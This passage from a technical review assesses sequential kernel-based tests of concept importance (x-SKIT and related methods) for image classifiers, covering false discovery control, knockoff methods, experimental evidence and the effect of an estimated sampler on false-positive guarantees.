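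The FDR can't be much worse than this. An irrelevant concept that peaks between 140 and 280 is reported only if the list has at least two concepts, so it adds at most 1/2 to the false discovery proportion. One that peaks between 93.3 and 140 adds at most 1/3, and so on. In the worst case, an irrelevant concept's peak has a probability of 1/280 of falling in each of these ranges, so the FDR is at most 14 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/14)/280 = 16%, the same bound as for BH.

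Real tests are unlikely to depend on each other in such a contrived way. x-SKIT can draw fresh embeddings for each concept's test. For a fixed classifier and scan, the tests are then independent, and so are the p-values obtained by taking the reciprocal of each test's highest wealth. Wang and Ramdas cite a theorem by Blanchard and Roquain that a self-consistent procedure controls the FDR at α for independent p-values, as long as lowering a p-value never shortens the list. The greedy rule meets this condition. Teneggi and Sulam's claim is therefore correct for x-SKIT with fresh draws, but for a different reason than the one they give.

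The theorem also assumes that the user fixed the maximum number of rounds in advance, as Teneggi and Sulam did. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026) gives an example in which two p-values are independent at every fixed time, but BH has an FDR above α if the user chooses when to stop after looking at the data.

### Stopping all the tests together

*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) covers the case where a user watches many betting tests at once. After each round, the user applies e-BH to the current wealths and can stop at any time, for example once the list has five concepts. The FDR is at most α if every game stays fair to someone who has seen the results of all the games so far.

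This condition can fail even if each game is fair on its own. In the paper's example, a bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. A second game uses the same coin tosses but is one toss ahead. After the first round, the user looks at the second game to see the first game's next toss, and continues only if it is heads. The four equally likely results are 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, so the wealth is no longer an e-value.

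Wang and colleagues prove that independent games always meet the condition, which covers x-SKIT with fresh draws for each concept. Games that share data can also meet it if each round's data are independent of everything in earlier rounds. They don't discuss tests of concepts, but the consequence for the population tests, SKIT and c-SKIT, seems clear. If every concept's test uses the same scans in the same order, no test can reveal a scan that another has yet to bet on. If the tests go through the scans in different orders or at different speeds, they can leak information just as the coin tosses do. SKIT uses two scans per round and c-SKIT only one, so a user who runs both on the same scans has to make them go through the scans at the same rate.

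For 14 concepts at α = 0.05, the upper limits on the FDR are:

| | Fresh draws for each concept | Same scans, in step | Same scans, out of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-BH, all tests stopped together at any time | 5% | 5% | 16% |
| Greedy rule, number of rounds fixed in advance | 5% | 16% | 16% |

The 16% figures are worst-case limits, and the true FDR is probably much lower. A user who wants a 5% limit with any kind of shared data can fix the number of rounds in advance and apply e-BH to the final wealths.

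Wang and colleagues also describe a way to use a concept's highest past wealth. If M is the highest wealth so far, √M − 1 is a valid e-value whatever the user has seen in other games. But this reduces the wealth sharply, so a concept has to peak at 281² = 78,961 to get an e-value of 280. Other formulas reduce it less, but even the best choice from the family they suggest requires a peak of about 6,700.

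### Many conditioning sets

Each concept also has a separate null hypothesis for every conditioning set S. In one experiment, Teneggi and Sulam run 100 tests per concept, each with a random S. They call a concept important if its rejection rate is above α, and describe this criterion as statistically valid.

Calling a concept important whenever its rejection rate exceeds 5% isn't valid in the usual sense. Suppose a concept doesn't matter for any S, and each test has exactly a 5% chance of a false positive. The rejection rate will average 5%, but in any one set of 100 tests it has a 38% chance of being higher. To keep the chance of wrongly calling the concept important below 5%, we would have to require at least ten rejections out of 100.

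The correction for multiple concepts reduces the problem. If seven of the 14 concepts matter and the tests always find them, an irrelevant concept passes only if its wealth reaches 35, which happens at most 2.9% of the time. The chance that its rejection rate is above 5% is then about 7%. The risk therefore depends on how many of the other concepts matter, which the user doesn't know.

A rejection rate clearly above 5% shows that the concept matters for some S, but possibly for very few. When S contains one other concept, there are 13 possible choices of S. If a concept matters for only one of them, and the test always detects it in that case, its rejection rate would be about 12%. It would almost certainly count as important, although it makes no difference given any of the other 12 concepts.

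Averaging the wealths would combine the tests better. Wang and Ramdas point out that the average of several e-values is always an e-value, even if they depend on each other. If a concept doesn't matter for any S, its average wealth over the 100 tests therefore has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more. The user could also apply e-BH to the 14 averages. This would still show only that a concept matters for at least one S, a problem the user can avoid by choosing a single S in advance.

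### Knockoffs for concepts

Several other methods control errors across many concepts or parts of a network, but they all test populations rather than single predictions. Two of them use knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues developed alongside the conditional randomization test.

A knockoff is a fake copy of a variable. The user generates copies of all the variables without looking at the outcome, in such a way that swapping any variable with its copy leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They then fit one model to the real variables and the copies together and compute W_j, the size of variable j's coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient. If the variable is irrelevant, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values is therefore an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are false. To keep the FDR below q, the user picks the smallest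 threshold t for which

(1 + number of W_j ≤ −t) / (number of W_j ≥ t) ≤ q,

and reports every variable with W_j ≥ t.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method must report either at least 1/q concepts or none. The minimum is ten concepts at q = 0.1 and 20 at q = 0.05, so at q = 0.05 the method can't report any if only 14 are tested.

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, apply knockoffs to classifiers that first compute concepts and then predict the class with a linear model. Their null hypothesis is that a concept has a coefficient of zero in the best linear prediction of the true class label from all the concepts. They tested the method on CelebA face photographs with artificial labels, so they knew which concepts mattered. Knockoffs kept the false discovery rate below the target of 0.1,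 while selecting concepts with nonzero coefficients in a sparse regression usually did not.

With real labels, however, the method selected more than 80% of the concepts. For a classifier of coloured digits, these included colour and brightness. Xu and colleagues call these false positives, but they may well be correct findings under the paper's own null hypothesis. As they explain, nearly every learned concept has some relation to the label, so almost no coefficient is exactly zero. When they trained the concepts with a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero, the method no longer selected colour or brightness. But this changes the classifier, so it wouldn't help explain an existing one.

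### Knockoffs for features of a language model

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The language model was Pythia-70M, and the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features and tested whether each was related to the label after accounting for the others. At q = 0.1, the method selected 129 features.

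The FDR is an average over repeated studies, so the paper is wrong to say that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The share of false findings in this study could be 2% or 20%. Even the average is uncertain, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the features followed a normal distribution, but features in a sparse autoencoder are often zero for most inputs. One of the three highest-ranked features was active for only 5% of inputs. The other 75% of the features may also carry relevant signal that the method lacked the power to detect, although the paper concludes that they carry none.

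A claim about the actual share of false findings requires a different guarantee. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) controls the false discovery exceedance, the probability that this share is above a chosen limit. With a limit of 10% and a probability of 5%, a researcher could say with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the findings are false. Carlson's method tests around 10,000 features of texts such as survey answers, for example to find out whether an experimental treatment changed how often people mention politics. The method can also limit the probability of k or more false positives, which is less strict than controlling the FWER. Both guarantees are approximate and require large samples.

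None of these corrections changes what the null hypothesis is about. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared statistical associations with the effects of changing a feature inside the model. They studied four language models with sparse autoencoders, and selected features with a test of association followed by a BH correction. For each feature, they used a regression on ordinary prompts to predict how much the output would change if the feature were altered. They then calculated the actual effect of a small change from gradients, and it was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% of the predicted effect.

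Guo and colleagues also switched features off one at a time. When this changed the output, gradients correctly predicted whether it would go up or down in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. They cite Enkhbayar's paper as an example of work that controls selection errors but does not test the effects of such interventions.

### Testing a tree of network units

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* presents CUTTIE, a method that controls the family-wise error rate (FWER). CUTTIE groups correlated units into a tree of clusters, with the whole layer at the top and single units at the bottom. The null hypothesis for a cluster is that its units carry no information about the measured outcome beyond what the rest of the layer carries. CUTTIE tests a cluster only after rejecting the null for the larger cluster that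 contains it.

A cluster of |C| units in a layer of M is tested at level α|C|/M. With α = 0.05 and a layer of 32 units, the level is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.025 for a cluster of 16 and 0.0016 for a single unit. This keeps the FWER at or below α because the largest clusters for which the null is true don't overlap, so their levels add up to at most α. The method can't falsely reject a smaller cluster inside one of these without first falsely rejecting the larger one.

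In simulations with 32 units, the chance of at least one false positive (the FWER) stayed close to 5% in every scenario. Picking the units with the highest average scores instead led to at least one uninformative unit being selected almost every time. Testing clusters was most useful when units came in nearly redundant pairs. The method needed at least 2,000 samples to reliably detect the individual units, but found a cluster within almost every pair even with 200.

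The researchers then applied CUTTIE to a network that predicts how accessible a stretch of zebrafish DNA is in 12 cell types. They selected 112 of 352 units across five layers, with a total FWER of at most 2.5%. This is a much stronger guarantee than an FDR of 10%, although it holds only approximately and depends on how well the underlying regressions fit. Many of the first-layer units matched DNA patterns that biologists already associate with those cell types.

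| Method | Null hypothesis | Guarantee | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The concept has a coefficient of zero in the best linear prediction of the label | FDR ≤ 0.1 | Selected over 80% of concepts without the extra penalty |
| Enkhbayar | The feature has no relation to the label beyond the other features | FDR ≤ 0.1 | Selected 129 of 512 features |
| CUTTIE | The cluster carries no information about the outcome beyond the rest of the layer | FWER ≤ 0.025 | Selected 112 of 352 units |

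All three null hypotheses concern the true label or a measured outcome across many inputs, so rejecting one wouldn't show the radiologist whether spiculation affected the malignancy score of a particular scan.

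## How well do the tests perform in experiments?

Teneggi and Sulam tried their tests on five datasets. They built two of them and knew which concepts made no difference, so they could count false positives. The other three consist of photographs. Nobody knows which null hypotheses are true for those, so the results can show only whether the findings look plausible.

| Data | Tests | Are the true nulls known? | What the results can show |
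|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian variables | SKIT, c-SKIT, x-SKIT | yes | false positive rate and power |
| Coloured digits | SKIT, c-SKIT, x-SKIT | yes, almost exactly | false positive rate and power |
| Birds (CUB) | x-SKIT | no | match with human annotations |
| Everyday objects (Imagenette) | SKIT, c-SKIT, x-SKIT | no | agreement between models |
| Mammals (AwA2) | SKIT, c-SKIT | no | match with annotations of whole species |

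### Gaussian data

The simplest experiment uses three random numbers in place of concept scores. Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and normally distributed, with means of 1 and −1, and Z₃ is Z₁ plus noise. All three sources of randomness have a standard deviation of 1. The response is

Y = S(β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂Z₃ + β₃Z₃) + a little noise,

where S is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For x-SKIT, the model's output is the same formula without the noise.

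For each test, there is one number that makes the null hypothesis true when it is set to 0:

| Test | Null hypothesis | True if |
|---|---|---|
| SKIT | Y is independent of Z₂ | β₂ = 0 |
| c-SKIT | Y is independent of Z₁ given Z₂ and Z₃ | β₁ = 0 |
| x-SKIT | With Z₃ fixed at z₃, also fixing Z₂ leaves the output's distribution unchanged | z₃ = 0 |

The x-SKIT null depends on the product Z₂Z₃. If z₃ = 0, the product is 0 whatever Z₂ is, so the output varies only with Z₁, which is unrelated to Z₂. If z₃ has any other value, Z₂ affects the output.

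The draws in this experiment are exact. For example, given Z₃, Z₁ is normal with mean (Z₃ + 1)/2 and variance 1/2, so c-SKIT can sample it directly.

Teneggi and Sulam ran each test 100 times at α = 0.05, with up to 1,000 samples per run. They plot the rejection rates without listing them, and report that all three tests stayed within the 5% limit when the null was true. A hundred runs give only a rough estimate of that rate. A faulty test with a true false positive rate of 10% would still have about a 6% chance of rejecting in five or fewer of 100 runs. But the proof already guarantees the limit when the draws are exact, so the simulation mainly checks the code.

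The experiment is more informative about power. The tests rejected sooner as the dependence grew stronger, which supports ranking concepts by rejection time. For x-SKIT, Teneggi and Sulam varied z₃ between −0.1 and 0.1, and the test detected shifts in the output in both directions.

The exception was c-SKIT with a linear kernel, which never rejected, even for the largest values of β₁. With linear kernels, c-SKIT compares the averages of products such as Y·Z₁·Z₃ in the real and the altered data. These averages do differ when β₁ is above 0, so the test seems to have failed because the payoffs are tiny. When β₁ is 0.2, about the largest value in the plot, and the other two coefficients are 0, even a bettor who knew the true difference and staked everything would typically not double their money in 1,000 rounds. A much longer test might therefore succeed. Teneggi and Sulam instead attribute the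 failure to the kernel not being characteristic, and conclude that more data would not help. Under either explanation, a Gaussian kernel is the better choice.

### Counting coloured digits

The second experiment replaces the formula with a trained network. Each image is a 4 × 4 grid with handwritten digits in some of its cells, and the concepts are the numbers of digits of each kind. Teneggi and Sulam chose these numbers so that some depend on others:

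- The numbers of orange threes, blue zeros, blue twos and purple sevens are independent of each other.
- There are one to three green fives. The number is one more than the number of blue zeros with probability 3/4, and each of the other two values has probability 1/8.
- As described earlier, an extra red three has a probability of 90% if orange threes times green fives is at least 3, and 10% otherwise.

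They trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on 50,000 such images to count every kind of digit, and it was more than 99% accurate on 10,000 new ones. The tested output is the predicted number of red threes. Because the network is so accurate, its predictions should follow almost the same pattern of dependence as the digits themselves. The program that made the images can make new ones with any chosen numbers of digits, so the draws are again exact, and they are whole images instead of embeddings.

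The population tests mostly gave the correct results. Blue twos and purple sevens have no connection with red threes, and SKIT rejected the null for them at a rate no higher than α. Blue zeros are related to red threes only through green fives, and c-SKIT with a Gaussian kernel also kept the rejection rate for blue zeros within α. With a linear kernel, it again almost never rejected anything. With only 100 samples, however, c-SKIT ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the green fives. Limiting false positives doesn't prevent such mistakes, because the ranking includes concepts for which the test never rejects the null.

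For single images, Teneggi and Sulam used x-SKIT to test whether the number of green fives matters once the number of orange threes is fixed. They show one image each with zero, one and two orange threes, and ran the test 100 times per image with up to 400 rounds:

| Orange threes in the image | Do the green fives matter? | x-SKIT's rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no, the product is always 0 | within the 5% limit |
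| 1 | yes | close to 100% |
| 2 | yes | close to 100% |

This is the best evidence that x-SKIT works on a real network. On the same network, the same concept passed for two images and failed for the third, as it should have. A global test could not have shown this difference.

It was a fairly easy case, though, because fixing the number of green fives always changes the probability of an extra red three by 27 or 53 percentage points. Averaged over all images with one orange three, that probability is 37%. It rises to 90% if there are also three green fives, and falls to 10% if there are one or two. With two orange threes, the probability is 63%, and fixing the number of green fives moves it to 90% or 10%. The high rejection rates don't show how often x-SKIT would detect a change of five points, which may be closer to what a radiologist needs.

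Teneggi and Sulam also ran Grad-CAM on these images. Its heatmaps marked only the red threes, whether or not the number of green fives mattered. They argue that such a map could mislead users because it doesn't show that the prediction depends on the fives. This matters most for sensitive attributes such as skin colour and sex, which a heatmap over a face can't tell apart. But the comparison doesn't show that Grad-CAM was wrong, because it measures something different from the tests. The network may well count red threes using only the parts of the image that contain them.

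### Birds and human annotations

The main experiment with x-SKIT on photographs uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. People annotated each picture with 312 attributes, such as "has orange bill", and recorded how sure they were. Teneggi and Sulam took ten pictures from each of the ten species the models classified best. They ran x-SKIT on eight vision-language models (three versions of CLIP and five similar models), which were on average 89.5% accurate on the ten species.

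For each picture, they tested 14 attributes. Seven were present in the picture and much more common in the pictured species than among birds in general. They chose the other seven at random from the absent attributes. They ran 100 tests of up to 200 rounds on each attribute, with random conditioning sets, and counted it as important if its rejection rate was above 5%.

The results are given as F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged attributes that are correct) and recall (the share of correct attributes that are flagged), where an attribute counts as correct if it is present in the picture. Flagging all seven present attributes and one absent one would give an F1 of 0.93, while flagging all 14 attributes would give 0.67.

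| Size of S | F1 score | Rank agreement between models | Importance agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Rank agreement is a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. It is 1 if two models rank the concepts in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. Importance agreement is the share of concepts that have the same test result for both models. The paper prints these values with percent signs, such as "0.96%", but the signs must be misprints, since otherwise the results would differ for almost every concept.

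Teneggi and Sulam expected the lower F1 with four concepts in S, since a concept's effect often shrinks as S grows.

An F1 of 0.93 is weak evidence that x-SKIT finds the concepts that matter to a prediction, partly because the same human annotations supplied both the concept scores and the correct answers. Teneggi and Sulam scored each concept 1 if it was annotated as present and 0 if absent, so that they could examine the test separately from the models' ability to recognise attributes. But with these scores, a rule that labelled every concept scored 1 as important would get a perfect F1 without running the classifier.

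A concept's presence also differs from its importance, as the earlier examples with grass showed, so a perfect test of the local null hypothesis could get an F1 well below 1.

The choice of attributes also made a high score likely. x-SKIT draws embeddings at random from the photographs whose annotations match the fixed attributes. Suppose, for simplicity, that S is empty and 4% of the birds have a pink nape. For a bird without a pink nape, fixing this attribute removes only 4% of the photographs from the draw. With any classifier, this can change the probability of a high class score by at most four percentage points, and x-SKIT is unlikely to detect such a small change in 200 rounds.

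When a bird does have a pink nape, fixing that attribute limits the draws to the 4% of photographs that share it. Each species makes up about 0.5% of the collection, so if every bird of the same species has a pink nape, the species' share of the draws rises from 0.5% to 12.5%. Any classifier that recognises the species will then give high scores much more often. Rare attributes therefore tend to pass when they are present and fail when they are absent, however the classifier recognises the bird.

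The four example rankings fit this account. In three of them, all seven present attributes come before all seven absent ones. In the fourth, which is for a bird with a blue crown and a grey breast, "small (5–9 in)" is present but comes last. Many birds are small, so presumably most of the photographs could still be drawn after the size was fixed.

The agreement between models is less surprising for the same reasons. The same annotations served as concept scores for all eight models, and x-SKIT drew from the same photographs for each. The models differed only in the class scores they gave those photographs, and most classified most of the birds correctly.

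Teneggi and Sulam did not compare x-SKIT with another method on the birds. Two existing methods could have ranked the same 14 attributes, although neither limits false positives for a single prediction in the way x-SKIT does. CAVLI, which Teneggi and Sulam cite as earlier work on local concept importance, and the integrated conceptual sensitivity of Schrouff and colleagues both score a concept for a single image. Teneggi and Sulam are therefore wrong that x-SKIT is the first method to provide local explanations in terms of concepts, which is the reason they give for making no comparison.

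### When the concept scores come from the model

In normal use, nobody has annotated the image, and the concept scores come from the model's own text encoder. Teneggi and Sulam tested this case on Imagenette, a set of 13,394 photographs from ten classes that are easy to tell apart, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. The eight models classified about 99% of the photographs correctly.

They ran x-SKIT on two photographs per class, 20 in all, testing 14 concepts for each. Ten of the concepts came from SpLiCe, a method that describes an image's embedding as a combination of a few words. The other four were the concepts with the smallest weights in a concept bottleneck surrogate for that class. x-SKIT also had to estimate the distribution of the embeddings here, which weakens the guarantee on false positives.

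| Size of S | Rank agreement between models | Importance agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

(The text of the NeurIPS version gives 0.71 as the rank agreement, but its own table has 0.59.)

Both kinds of agreement are clearly lower than for the birds. An importance agreement of 0.71 means that the test results for two models differed on about four of the 14 concepts. If ten of the 14 concepts were flagged at random for each model, the results would still agree on 59% of the concepts on average. Teneggi and Sulam attribute the drop to the models' own concept scores and the estimated distribution. The experiment changed both at once, so we can't tell which matters more.

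It is also unclear how much the test results should agree across models, and agreement is poor evidence that the findings are correct. Two models can classify the same photograph correctly for different reasons, in which case a good test should give different results. If two text encoders both confuse a concept with the species or scene it usually appears with, the tests may agree on a finding that means something other than what the word suggests.

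The example rankings include both sensible and odd results. For a picture of an English springer in water, the top five concepts are "spaniel", "fetch", "cane", "stick" and "swimming", in that order. "Fishing" is seventh, although it had one of the four smallest weights in the surrogate for the class. For a picture of a French horn, "obsolete" is fifth, ahead of "sailor" and "polishing". It is hard to tell whether this is a mistake, because the model may have learned to associate brass instruments with old things, or the vector for "obsolete" may represent something else.

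Imagenette has no concept annotations that could settle such cases. Teneggi and Sulam left for future work the study of whether the rankings match people's intuitions. Even a good match would not show that a ranking is correct, because people may expect a classifier to rely on the same things they do.

### A comparison with surrogates

The only comparisons with another concept method are for whole classes, on the AwA2 and Imagenette datasets. AwA2 contains 37,322 photographs of 50 animal species and lists attributes for each species. Teneggi and Sulam took the ten species that the models classified best and tested 20 attributes for each, ten that the species has and ten that it lacks. They compared SKIT and c-SKIT with post-hoc concept bottleneck models, counting each method's top ten attributes as its findings.

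| Method | Classification accuracy | Rank agreement between models | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKIT | 99.5% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| c-SKIT | 99.5% | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Bottleneck surrogate | 95.1% | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The tests have the higher accuracy simply because they leave the original classifier as it is. On Imagenette, the surrogate also had the lowest rank agreement, at 0.45 against 0.51 for SKIT and 0.54 for c-SKIT. F1 scores are available only for AwA2. Each method picks ten of 20 attributes, ten of which are correct, so picking at random would give an average F1 of 0.50. SKIT found 6.5 of the ten correct attributes on average, a little better than chance, while c-SKIT and the surrogate were close to chance.

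Teneggi and Sulam used the top ten because most attributes had rejection rates above 5%, including many that the species lacks. For zebras, SKIT ranked "spots" second, after "stripes". These rejections need not be false positives. A model's score for "spots" may really be related to its score for "zebra" across a population of photographs, if only because zebras get unusually high or low scores for spots. But a user who concluded that zebras have spots would be wrong, and a test that flags nearly every concept doesn't help much in choosing between them.

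This F1 of 0.65 is probably lower than the 0.93 for the birds because the concept scores for the mammals came from the models, whereas people provided those for the birds. The difference is probably not due to x-SKIT being a better test than SKIT. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP gave a bird's body part about the same score whether or not the part was there, so tests that rely on such scores may do much worse than the bird experiment suggests.

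### Independent evidence

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of these experiments and no application of x-SKIT by other researchers. Recent work on related tests concerns whole populations rather than the role of concepts in a single prediction. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, developed a betting test of conditional independence and tried it on synthetic data and on questions of fairness. They designed it for cases where the user has to estimate a conditional distribution, because earlier sequential tests are fragile there. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) proposes testing whether a feature matters to a model by comparing the model's error with the real feature to its error with a random replacement.

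The evidence that x-SKIT limits false positives for single predictions therefore comes from one formula and one digit-counting network, both with exact draws. Teneggi and Sulam used no medical images, so the radiologist has no direct evidence of how often the test would detect that spiculation mattered in cases where it did.

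## What happens to the guarantee when the sampler is only estimated?

The proof that x-SKIT limits false positives assumes that the sampler draws embeddings from their true distribution given certain concept scores. Teneggi and Sulam could do this only in their synthetic experiments. For photographs or lung scans, the user has to estimate the sampler from a finite collection of images.

### How the estimated sampler works

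For Imagenette, Teneggi and Sulam start with a collection of images and compute each one's embedding and concept scores. To draw an embedding with the scores of some concepts fixed, their sampler takes these steps:

1. Give every image a weight. Images whose scores for the fixed concepts are close to those of the explained image get the highest weights, and the weights fall off along a bell curve. The width of the curve is the bandwidth ν.
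2. Pick an image at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Make a list of target scores. The fixed concepts keep the explained image's scores, and the others take the picked image's scores plus some normal noise.
4. Find the real image whose scores are closest to the whole list, and return its embedding.

Steps 1 to 3 are a weighted kernel density estimate, which builds a smooth distribution by placing a small bell curve on each data point. Step 4 ensures that the head receives only embeddings of real images. It also means the user doesn't have to model an embedding of several hundred numbers.

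Teneggi and Sulam set the bandwidth through the effective sample size,

n_eff = (w_1 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + … + w_n²),

where w_i is the weight of image i. Four equal weights give 4, while weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 2² / 1.5 = 2.7. They adjust ν so that n_eff is always 2,000.

The birds need no density estimate because their annotations are binary. The sampler picks uniformly among the matching photographs.

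### What a larger effective sample size does

A larger effective sample size requires a wider bandwidth, which makes the weights more equal and the conditioning weaker. In the limit of equal weights, step 2 does not depend on the fixed scores, and only step 4 uses them.

Even an effective sample size of 2,000, about a fifth of Imagenette's 9,469 training photographs, can mean weak conditioning. Suppose the scores for "water" follow a normal distribution, and the explained photograph scores two standard deviations above the mean. Few photographs score that high, so the sampler has to give substantial weight to many with lower scores. We calculate that the photographs it picks in step 2 would average only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean.

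Now suppose the user also fixes "grass", which is unrelated to water and for which this photograph also scores two standard deviations above average. If the sampler adjusts the bandwidth to get back to 2,000, the average water score of the picked photographs falls to 1.0, so they match this photograph less closely on water. Step 4 partly corrects this, but it has to match 14 scores at once and may not find a photograph close to all of them. If the class score depends on water, grass could then seem to matter when it doesn't.

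Weak conditioning can also cause false positives when concepts are correlated. In the earlier example with sticks and tails, "stick" makes no difference to the dog score once we fix "tail". But suppose 20% of the photographs the sampler returns have no tail, even though we fixed "tail". The dog score is then high in 74% of draws. If we also fix "stick", 96% of the draws have a tail, because sticks mostly appear with tails, and the dog score is high in 87%. Given enough rounds, x-SKIT would call "stick" important.

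This is a known problem with tests that sort a continuous variable into bins. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* that two variables can be independent given the exact value of a third but dependent given only its bin, so such tests lose their guarantee on false positives. A smaller effective sample size would tighten the conditioning but leave fewer images to draw from.

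### A valid test of a different null hypothesis

An estimated sampler doesn't make the game unfair in every sense. Once the user has fixed the collection of images, each round still draws two independent outputs. If the two estimated distributions give the same distribution of outputs, the game is fair for the same reason as with exact draws. The test therefore limits false positives at α for the null hypothesis

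g(Ĥ_{S∪{j}}) =ᵈ g(Ĥ_S),

where the hats mark draws from the estimated sampler.

This null is almost never true. Both estimated distributions are lists of real images with a probability for each. A classifier gives nearly every image a slightly different score, so the output distributions can match only if the probabilities match. Burns and colleagues found the same problem with pixels.

Burns and colleagues define a feature's importance with respect to a particular conditional distribution Q, which makes the dependence on a sampler explicit. A user of x-SKIT could likewise report that a concept matters relative to a given collection and sampler. But the radiologist wants to know about scans in general, not just those in one hospital's archive.

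### Why more computation can make things worse

The following calculation, which is not in Teneggi and Sulam's paper, shows how large the problem can be. Suppose matching is exact, as for the birds, and 2,000 images match the attributes in S, of which 200 also match attribute j. Suppose also that the intended null is true, so that also fixing j leaves the distribution of the output unchanged in the whole population. The 200 images are then like a random selection from the 2,000.

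Even so, the average output of the 200 will differ a little from that of the 2,000. If outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the typical gap is

√(1/200 − 1/2,000) = 0.067.

The gap arises by chance from which images are in the collection, and drawing from the same images again doesn't remove it. Whether a test detects it depends on the number of draws. With 200 draws of each kind, the difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of √(2/200) = 0.1, so a test will usually miss a gap of 0.067. With 20,000 draws of each kind, the standard error is 0.01, and the same gap is nearly seven times that.

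An ordinary two-sided test of the averages at α = 0.05 would then have these false positive rates for the intended null, averaged over many possible collections:

| Draws of each kind | Standard error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 0.032 | 40% |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 77% |

x-SKIT is slower to detect small differences, which protects it here. With a Gaussian kernel of typical bandwidth, a bettor who knew both pools of images and staked everything would earn about 0.002 per round on average, and would typically need around 1,800 rounds to reach a wealth of 20. Teneggi and Sulam stopped after 200. In this example, their test would rarely pick up the accidental gap. After 20,000 rounds, however, it would almost certainly reject a null that is true in the population.

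With an estimated sampler, more computation can raise the error rate for the null the user cares about. Ville's inequality still controls false positives however long the user continues the test, but only for the null about this particular collection of images. Repeating the test with new draws doesn't help, because every repetition uses the same images and so has the same gap between the two nulls.

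Using more images would reduce the typical gap. It would fall to 0.021 if the pools were ten times as large, with 20,000 and 2,000 images.

For binary attributes, the user can also avoid relying on an estimated sampler. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a local permutation test, which shuffles values only among data points that agree on the variable being held fixed. For a single photograph, the user could take the 2,000 images that match S and compare the 200 that match j with the other 1,800. They would then shuffle which images count as matching j and see how often the difference is at least as large. If the images are an independent sample from the population, this test limits false positives for the intended null, however many shuffles the user runs. The number of images limits its power.

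### Why no method can do without assumptions

We can't match images exactly when concept scores are continuous, because almost no two images have the same score. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) shows that this limit is fundamental. It proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that a test of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z can't both limit false positives for every distribution and have power above α.

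The proof hides X inside Z. Suppose X and Y are dependent given Z, and one data point has Z = 0.4837 and X = 0.62. Replace Z with 0.48370000062, which has the digits of X far down its decimal expansion. The new Z is almost the same number as before, but anyone who knows it exactly can read off X. X therefore adds no information about Y once we know the new Z, and the null is true. A test that often rejects for the original data will also reject for the altered data, where rejecting is an error. (Shah and Peters use binary digits and add noise to keep the distribution continuous.)

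Testing unconditional independence doesn't have this problem, because a permutation test is always valid for it. Shah and Peters also note that their result applies to comparing two conditional distributions and requires Z to be continuous. If Z takes only the values 1 and 2, we can run an ordinary test separately on the samples with each value, as in the local permutation test.

Shah and Peters' theorem is about whole populations, but a simpler argument gives much the same result for the local null. With continuous scores, no scan in the archive has exactly this nodule's size score. Spiculation could affect the malignancy score at every size except within a tiny range around this one. The archive would almost certainly contain no scan in that range, so the data would look the same whether the local null was true or false.

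To estimate the sampler, we have to assume that images with similar concept scores have similar distributions of outputs. The weights in the density estimate depend on this assumption, which is usually reasonable, but the proof for exact draws needs no such assumption about the data. Shah and Peters point out that conditional independence is testable if we know the distribution of X given Z. x-SKIT meets this condition by assuming exact draws, so the difficulty of testing conditional independence returns when the sampler is estimated.

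### How much error can a test tolerate?

Several papers limit the damage when a sampler is slightly wrong. Berrett and colleagues study the conditional randomization test. They measure the sampler's error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The false positive rate is at most

α + total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of all n draws together.

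They also prove that this bound can't be improved in general. With enough simulated copies, some choice of statistic and α makes the excess almost as large as the distance. They expect simple statistics, such as a correlation, to be less sensitive.

Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy (2022), in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X*, prove the same bound for sequential tests based on e-values, which the user may stop at any time up to round N. They note that the bound becomes useless if N grows while the amount of data used to estimate the sampler stays the same. This is the closest published parallel to the calculation with 200 and 2,000 images.

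The same argument applies to x-SKIT. A run of T rounds uses 2T outputs, so an estimated sampler can raise the probability of a false positive by at most the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of those outputs. Small errors can add up over many rounds. If each draw is off by 0.001, 200 rounds could add as much as 400 × 0.001 = 0.4, which raises the limit on the false positive probability from 5% to 45%.

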